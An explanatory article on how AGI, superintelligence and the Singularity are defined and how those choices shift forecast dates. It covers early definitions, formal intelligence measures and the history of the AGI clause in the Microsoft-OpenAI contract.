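# Definitions of AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity, and how they change forecast dates

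## What are AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible kind of AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It could draft a contract, plan an experiment and learn an unfamiliar game, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far above human level in nearly all domains. The Singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life or makes the future impossible to predict. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters have predicted dates for all three, and their dates differ by decades, partly because they define the terms differently.

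The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, does this better than the world's top scientists but has no other use. How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but not very good.

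Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, combined the two scales in a grid, with narrow and general AI as columns and levels of performance as rows. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A system reaches "Competent AGI" when it at least matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level best fits most earlier uses of the term "AGI". At their top general level, superintelligence, a system outperforms every human. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher bar for superintelligence, above the ability of large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They set AGI at about the ability of the median person, so a machine that only matched human experts at everything would fall between the two.

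The Singularity is a process or a period, not a level of ability, so it has no place on this scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as levels of capability, and mentions a "singularity" only when describing how one level might lead to the next. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next generation. If this effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, it is usually called an intelligence explosion.

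The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. A quantity that grows at a constant rate never becomes infinite, but if the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, the curve can reach infinity at a finite date, and that point is a singularity. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the term for any very rapid take-off of AI, including kinds that involve no mathematical singularity, and that in finite systems friction normally slows growth long before that point. Ray Kurzweil, who has written two books on the subject, expects the Singularity in 2045. A date for superintelligence is a separate forecast, because a superintelligent machine could exist for years while shortages of chips, energy or laboratory time slowed change around it.

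### The choices inside a definition

"Human-level" is not a usable threshold until its details are specified. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the strictest view, arguing that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. That objection is fair when the phrase is left undefined, but a forecaster needs less than a theorist and can set a usable threshold by deciding which tasks count; whether they include physical work; which humans provide the comparison; what cost, speed and reliability the machine must reach; whether one system must do everything; and whether the ability must only be demonstrated, or must be in use, or must already have changed society.

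Definitions differ on which tasks a machine must be able to do. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues point out may miss abilities without a clear market value, such as emotional intelligence. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers set a much higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that could do nineteen tasks in twenty would meet a standard of "most" but not "every". "Most" is also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom (2016), who coined the term HLMI in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "most human professions". They later conceded that it might have been better to specify whether they meant most professions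 or the professions that most working people do. A few occupations employ a very large share of workers, so a machine could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

The definitions differ more clearly on whether AGI must do physical work. Morris and colleagues count it as a bonus rather than a requirement, partly because robots lagged behind software when they wrote. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also leaves it out, and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that make human labour obsolete, including physical labour. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026) calls its goal "Physical AGI", which must act reliably in the physical world at a level comparable to capable humans.

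The human to whom AI is compared may be anyone from a typical adult to the best expert alive. One expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. Morris and colleagues define their percentiles only over adults who have the relevant skill, so their median writer of English is the median among fluent, literate people, which is a higher standard than the median of everyone. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets the standard at expert level and includes complex projects that last for months. People also become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard changes over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) avoids this by specifying the median person paid to do the task in 2019.

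Including cost in a definition can change the forecast date by years, even when nobody disputes what a machine can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. If a human firm charges $15,000 for the same job, the machine already meets a definition that ignores cost, but would take about eight years to meet one that includes the words "more cheaply". Requiring reliability can also delay the date. A language model that can attempt almost any piece of code or mathematics, but often gets it wrong, has breadth but lacks the performance that Morris and colleagues also require.

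Definitions also differ on whether they require a single system. A hundred specialised programs might together cover most human work without any of them being general. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey that asked for separate forecasts of AI systems that collectively manage a given share of human tasks and of a broadly capable system. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make and score forecasts, required a "single unified software system" in an early question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The distinction is not always clear, since Genewein and colleagues would count millions of copies of one model, working in parallel, as a single superintelligence.

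| Definition | Tasks | Physical work | Human comparison | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Not required | Median adult who has the skill | One |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Excluded | Expert | Not specified |
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Most human professions | Not excluded | Typical human | One |
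| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Not excluded | Human workers, on quality and cost | Many allowed |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Not excluded | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Many, collectively |
| Metaculus, early question | Four named tests | None in the tests | Typical college-educated person | One, unified |

### Capability, deployment and transformation

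An AI ability can exist long before it matters to anyone outside a laboratory. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this gap a critical source of confusion and split the arrival of AGI into three events. Capability existence is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when the ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

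The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, and measures each differently, from benchmark scores for invention to economic indicators for diffusion. The history of steam power supports this distinction. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power's gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy and the full benefit depended on moving workers into factories. It is unclear how far this precedent applies to AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads almost instantly over the internet, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough AI might speed up its own adoption.

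Definitions of AGI refer to different events in this sequence. Morris and colleagues require only a demonstration of ability, because laws, ethics or public resistance could keep a capable system out of use. At the other end, METR mentions a definition that is met only when the world economy grows by 10% a year.

Language models primarily drafted the RAND report, under human direction and fact-checking, and some of its statements misdescribe other people's work. Its summary says that "full automation of labor", a second milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption", though they suspect that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. The report also gives Müller and Bostrom's wording for Grace and colleagues' HLMI question, although Grace and colleagues had called their own version "more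 demanding" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It classifies the levels of Morris and colleagues under autonomous pursuit of goals, but their paper treats autonomy as separate from AGI. Each of these errors changes the threshold that a forecast date refers to. They do not affect the report's division into capability, deployment and transformation, which is RAND's own.

### What a forecast date is

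A careful forecast such as "AGI in 2032" summarizes a probability distribution, which spreads likelihood over many possible years. Metaculus has its users draw this distribution as a curve. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. It may not be the single most likely year.

In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the combined forecast had a median of July 2032. It gave a one-in-four chance of arrival before the end of November 2027, a one-in-four chance of arrival after December 2041, and a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199. The later quarter began more than nine years after the median, while the earlier one ended less than five years before it, so the forecast had a long tail of later dates that the median alone doesn't show.

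Surveys and forecasting platforms calculate median dates in different ways. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average crossed 50%. Either method can produce a date that hardly anyone in the group expects, if half of them expect the event soon and the rest expect it late in the century.

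To judge a forecast, people must be able to tell whether the event has happened. An operational definition states the event as observable tests. The resolution criteria of a forecasting question are the written rules for judging it. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, in that readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, whether the outcome meets the terms. The early Metaculus question on AGI required a system to pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation; score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam; and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. If anyone disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

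The drawback of such precise criteria is that a program could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down a job. By its own description, the question sets "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question about machines matching humans.

### One system, two bars

Suppose a company releases a system called Marlow in 2031. It keeps accounts, answers customers, writes software and prepares legal filings about as well as the median employee in each field. It cannot install a boiler or nurse a patient, and on some long projects it costs more than the people it would replace.

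One forecaster had said "AGI by 2032" and meant a system that could do most computer work at the level of the median employee. Another had said "no AGI before 2050" and meant one that could do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The first forecast was right, and Marlow is no evidence against the second. The forecasters may agree on everything Marlow can do, and may have agreed in advance on when such a system would appear, yet their dates suggest a disagreement of almost twenty years. A third person, waiting for a visible jump in productivity, might say in 2031 that AGI hasn't arrived. Anyone can check the claim "AGI by 2032" once it specifies the required capability, the probability, and the event that counts as arrival (a demonstration, wide use or a changed economy).

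## What did AGI mean before companies made it a goal?

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building products molecule by molecule. He feared that self-copying machines, or arms factories run entirely by AI, would let a country multiply its arsenal so quickly that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first.

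Gubrud's AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. It would acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It had to be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to copy the brain's design or be conscious.

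This definition already contains both senses of AGI. The ability to acquire general knowledge and reason with it is the broad sense, which doesn't depend on economic value. The ability to take over industrial operations is close to the economic sense that OpenAI's Charter adopted in 2018. Gubrud needed both because he argued that people, not materials or technology, had limited weapons development during the Cold War, since people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war. An AI that could reason but not take over their work would not have removed that limit.

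Gubrud also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. He thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because manufacturers could copy a trained system without putting each copy through twenty years of education, and the copies would never need rest. He expected AI to develop in unforeseen forms and bypass human equivalence. If he was right, there may be no year in which a machine is only equal to a person.

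### How Goertzel and Legg came to the same name

Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and the people who later made it popular had not read him. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too provocative. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he explained that narrow AI, meaning specialised programs, is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI, a very short history* (2024) wrongly says that the book coined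 the term in 2007, ten years after Gubrud used it.

Ray Kurzweil was already using a rival term, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He also objected that philosophers used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one, and an engineer could try to build a general system without taking a side on that.

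In their introduction to the book, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Unlike Gubrud, they did not mention industrial or military work, but they did require self-understanding. A system with no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition if its work did not require any, but it would not meet theirs.

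The word "general" was a problem from the start. Goertzel liked that it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure, but he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. He therefore treated generality as a matter of degree, separate from how intelligent a system is, much as Morris and colleagues later did in their grid.

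The analogy with IQ is also weaker than it looks. We can infer something about a person's other abilities from a high IQ score because people don't rely on a bundle of separate tricks for answering IQ questions. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a computer might do so, and could therefore get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else.

Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, tied generality to how a system copes with limits. Legg and Hutter quote his 1995 definition of intelligence as the ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a machine that has been given every answer, or enough computing power to try every possibility, does not need intelligence. Legg and Hutter disagreed, arguing that a definition does not need to mention limited resources if they are an unavoidable part of reality.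 They said it would be odd to deny that machines were intelligent because they ran on a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer. Similarly, they argued, a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not count as more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine and could be written as an equation. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part mathematically.

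An agent is anything that chooses actions, and after each action its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern, with the goal set by what the environment rewards.

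The agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it is expected to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. With this limit, they also don't have to decide how much less a late reward should count than an early one.

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an IQ test.

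To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because in general no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. The score of an agent π, summed over all environments μ, is then:

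Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In words, take the reward that the agent can expect in each environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward by alternating between the buttons. The third is chess. A chess program earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere, while a simple learning program does well with the buttons and badly at chess. The complexities here are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic simple.

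| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternation pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The chess program scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. The learner scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.625, five times as much, although it plays chess poorly. Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, noting that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

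The weights also make this measure different from economic usefulness. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10^30 times less weight, and describing a working mine or hospital would take far more than 100 extra bits. A machine could therefore be excellent at a few complex and valuable jobs and still score close to zero.

### What the score leaves undecided

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and it isn't always possible to tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without ever establishing it exactly. Legg and Hutter regarded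 this as a problem for testing, not for the definition. They suggested testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used such a measure to grade letter sequences by difficulty. It gave plausible results with people, but it only required subjects to spot patterns, not to act.

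A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The definition therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure all the programs. Suppose the example above used a different machine with the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and the single-button game takes 3. The chess program would then score 0.5 and the learner 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which reverses their order even though neither program has changed.

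Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could alter rankings, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect can be large. It describes an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. Leike and Hutter choose the weights so that this environment accounts for 99.9% of the total. Every agent that makes the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards.

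Leike and Hutter use similar constructions to prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It weighs all possible environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This gives it the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score can be close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

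They designed these machines to cause problems and call them unnatural. Their proofs do not show that choosing between two ordinary, simple machines would change the rating of any agent that people are likely to build. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then the choice of standard machine is arbitrary.

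The use of Occam's razor to weight environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this weighting. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots them. Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. That is reasonable if simple patterns usually hold, but it makes the score depend partly on a judgement about what the world is like.

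For forecasting, the scale's most important omission is a human score. Without one, even a perfect calculation of a machine's score would not show whether it had reached human level. AIXI has the highest possible score, but Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would rank. They suggested that people might not do especially well against some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

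### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The paper appeared a year after OpenAI's Charter but belongs with the older, broad sense of AGI, because it concerns the ability to learn rather than the value of the work a system does. Chollet's measure takes into account a system's priors (what it knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from its programmers), its experience (the practice or data it receives) and generalisation difficulty (how far new tasks differ from what it has already met).

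Suppose three programs each solve 80 out of 100 puzzles. The first has practised on ten million puzzles of the same kind. The second uses rules that its programmers wrote for solving them. The third has seen three examples and worked out the rest. By Chollet's measure, the third program is by far the most intelligent, because it reached the same skill with the least built-in knowledge and practice. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, says that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to give a system skill, which hides how well the system itself can generalise.

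Legg and Hutter's score accounts for only some of this. It favours quick learners, because slow ones lose rewards while they learn, but it does not penalise an agent for the knowledge it starts with. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers, and Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could do well by memorising AIXI's first moves. Such a table is the clearest example of what Chollet wanted to discount.

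Comparing a machine with a person in this way requires them to start from similar knowledge. Chollet proposed testing both on tasks that assume only what humans have more or less from birth. Lange (2020), in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, lists elementary geometry, arithmetic, physics and a sense of agency among these priors. Chollet based his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI benchmarks, on an explicit list of them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also centres the measure on humans, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

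Learning efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. An experienced surgeon who learns slowly can still do things that a quick student can't, and someone waiting for a machine to perform surgery will care about the surgeon's kind of ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Chollet's approach with being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure little beyond aptitude for those puzzles.

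### A scale without a finishing line

Forecasters who use the broad sense of AGI can count it as progress when systems handle more kinds of problems and need less preparation for each. With the formal versions, they can also measure that progress, at least in principle. Once people agree on a reference machine, or on a set of tasks and starting knowledge, they can say which of two systems is more general and track the scores from year to year.

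Forecasting a date for AGI requires choosing a point on that scale, and neither formal measure supplies one. Someone who predicts AGI by 2035 in Legg and Hutter's sense would have to name a score, and their theory gives no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Complete generality can't be the threshold if Goertzel is right that no real system will have it. ARC Prize, which calls the economic definition "an incorrect measure of intelligence", adds a threshold to Chollet's measure by defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. But this threshold, like any "human-level" one, can't be used until someone specifies which people and which tasks.

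Gubrud's definition comes closest to including a threshold for when AGI has arrived, which is when industry and the military no longer need a human mind for essentially any phase of their work. He based this threshold on the work people do rather than on a theory of intelligence.

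## How did AGI become an economic threshold?

Eight years after Gubrud's paper, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, also tied human-level AI to paid work. In a 2005 article he argued that if anyone achieved it, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He proposed this "employment test" as a replacement for the Turing test. He meant manual as well as office work, since the sample jobs in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper alongside receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) rates his test as more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes and earns a degree.

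Nilsson wanted researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He did not think it was enough to automate each job with a separate program.

Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, adopted Nilsson's statement as a "pragmatic" goal for the whole field in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a detailed scale for AGI, and that a high-level goal was the best researchers could agree on.

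### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI, founded as a research laboratory in December 2015, defined AGI in its April 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson had treated the automation of paid work as a consequence of human-level AI, whereas OpenAI made it the definition. The two are not equivalent, because a collection of programs might do most paid work without any of them being able to learn a new job, which Nilsson required and the Charter does not mention.

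The definition had a practical purpose from the beginning. OpenAI promised in the Charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. It suggested, as a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a forecast with a median date less than two years away, so whether OpenAI should stop competing depends partly on what it counts as AGI.

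OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning work. When Microsoft first invested in the company, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's webpage *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) used "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". A machine that had mastered fifty academic fields might still be unable to drive a van, while one that did the work of most clerks, drivers and shop assistants might satisfy the Charter without mastering any academic field.

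Even the Charter's wording leaves several things open:

- **"Highly autonomous"** has no stated minimum. A program that drafts a contract when a lawyer asks for one is less autonomous than a program that runs a case for six months. Complete independence would be too strict a requirement, since human employees have managers too.

- **"Outperform"** could refer to quality, speed, cost or some combination. It also seems to exclude a machine that merely equals people. Sarma and colleagues use a definition similar to the Charter's but accept work "at or above human level". Nor is it clear whether the human may use AI. An accountant with a good AI assistant may do better work than the assistant alone, even if the assistant does better work than an accountant without one.

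- **"Economically valuable work"** might or might not include unpaid work. A nursery worker earns wages for looking after a child and a parent does not. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, but Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", which would remove a large part of the economy.

- **"Most"** presumably means more than half, but half of the tasks, the working hours, the wages and the jobs are different amounts.

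### One AI, several answers

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations. Each occupation consists of 20 tasks that take up equal shares of the working day. An AI system is now better than the workers at some of these tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage per worker | Total wages | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million | 20 of 20 |
| Customer-service agent | 15 | $40,000 | $0.6 million | 20 of 20 |
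| Programmer | 15 | $100,000 | $1.5 million | 14 of 20 |
| Nurse | 30 | $80,000 | $2.4 million | 5 of 20 |
| Builder | 30 | $70,000 | $2.1 million | 2 of 20 |

Counted by tasks, the AI passes. It does better at 61 of the 100 tasks on the list.

The AI could do all the work of the bookkeepers and customer-service agents, 70% of the programmers' work, a quarter of the nurses' and a tenth of the builders'. In millions of dollars, the wages for that work are 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.05 + 0.6 + 0.21 = 2.96, or 42% of the total wage bill of 7.1. By working hours, the share is 46%. The AI is furthest from passing when counted by jobs, because it can take over only two whole occupations, which employ 25 of the 100 workers.

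The results differ because the office occupations involve many tasks but employ relatively few people, while most workers and wages are in nursing and building. If the definition covered only the three office occupations, the AI would pass by every measure, with 90% of the tasks, 83% of the wages and 25 of the 40 jobs.

AI can also change the value of work. Suppose that competition between AI suppliers cuts the price of everything the AI does better to a tenth of what people used to charge, and that customers buy the same amount as before. The value of that work falls from $2.96 million to about $0.3 million, while the work that people still do better remains worth $4.14 million. The AI's share of all economically valuable work falls from 42% to about 7%, although it has not lost any ability. If customers bought ten times as much at the lower price, the share would stay at 42%.

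Under a definition based on current prices, an AI could therefore keep mastering new jobs without ever reaching "most" of the value. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their wages in a particular year, but a fixed list becomes outdated as work changes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did. Letting customers correct their own bills online may eliminate half of the calls that a company's customer-service agents used to answer, and an AI's inability to handle those calls would then not reduce its economic value.

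### The Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, large sums of money for Microsoft and OpenAI depended on this definition. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would have no right to AGI if OpenAI achieved it.

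The contract became public only when it was made an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This matches the Charter's definition, except that the Charter says "systems", which could include a collection of specialised programs. The contract's singular wording suggests that one system must do it all.

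The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains the clause as a way to keep a potentially world-changing technology from belonging to a single profit-driven company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights through its interpretation of the word "most". Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

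In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI to their agreement. The Information reported the test, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors. OpenAI had capped what these investors could earn, and the maximum came to about $100 billion. The Decoder later reported that Microsoft's share was $92 billion at the time, and that the clause called this test "Sufficient AGI".

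When OpenAI could declare AGI depends on whether it had to earn the money or only show that it could. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, based on the same reporting, describes systems that "need to generate" the returns, and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If OpenAI had to earn the money, AGI was probably many years away. But the wording that Willison quotes fits the other reading, under which OpenAI's board could have declared AGI as soon as it judged a system capable of earning that much, even while the company was losing money.

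Profit is also a poor measure of ability. A company with the only AI that can do most office work could charge high prices and might well earn $100 billion. If three competitors released equally good systems a month later, its profits could collapse without its AI becoming any worse. A narrow product might conceivably earn $100 billion too, if enough people bought it. The profit test was easier to state than "most economically valuable work" because it measured OpenAI's business instead of what AI can do.

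By June 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI were in conflict over the clause. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) says that Microsoft asked to remove it and OpenAI refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such claims as "benchmark-hacking" and proposed a much higher standard, 10% annual growth in the world economy.

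The two companies revised the contract that October. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and products, which would continue through 2032 and include models built after AGI. It would still end Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would expire in 2030 at the latest), and its share of OpenAI's revenue. That share was reportedly 20%, or $2 billion of every $10 billion, which gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to want a declaration and Microsoft an equally strong reason to resist one.

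An outside panel reduced this conflict of interest but did not make the definition any clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had not announced who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Its title refers partly to Altman's remark two months earlier that AGI was "not a super useful term". In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026) that did not give the contractual definition of AGI but said that the definition, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, "remains the same".

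Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published amended terms that do not mention AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause was gone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report, confirms that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

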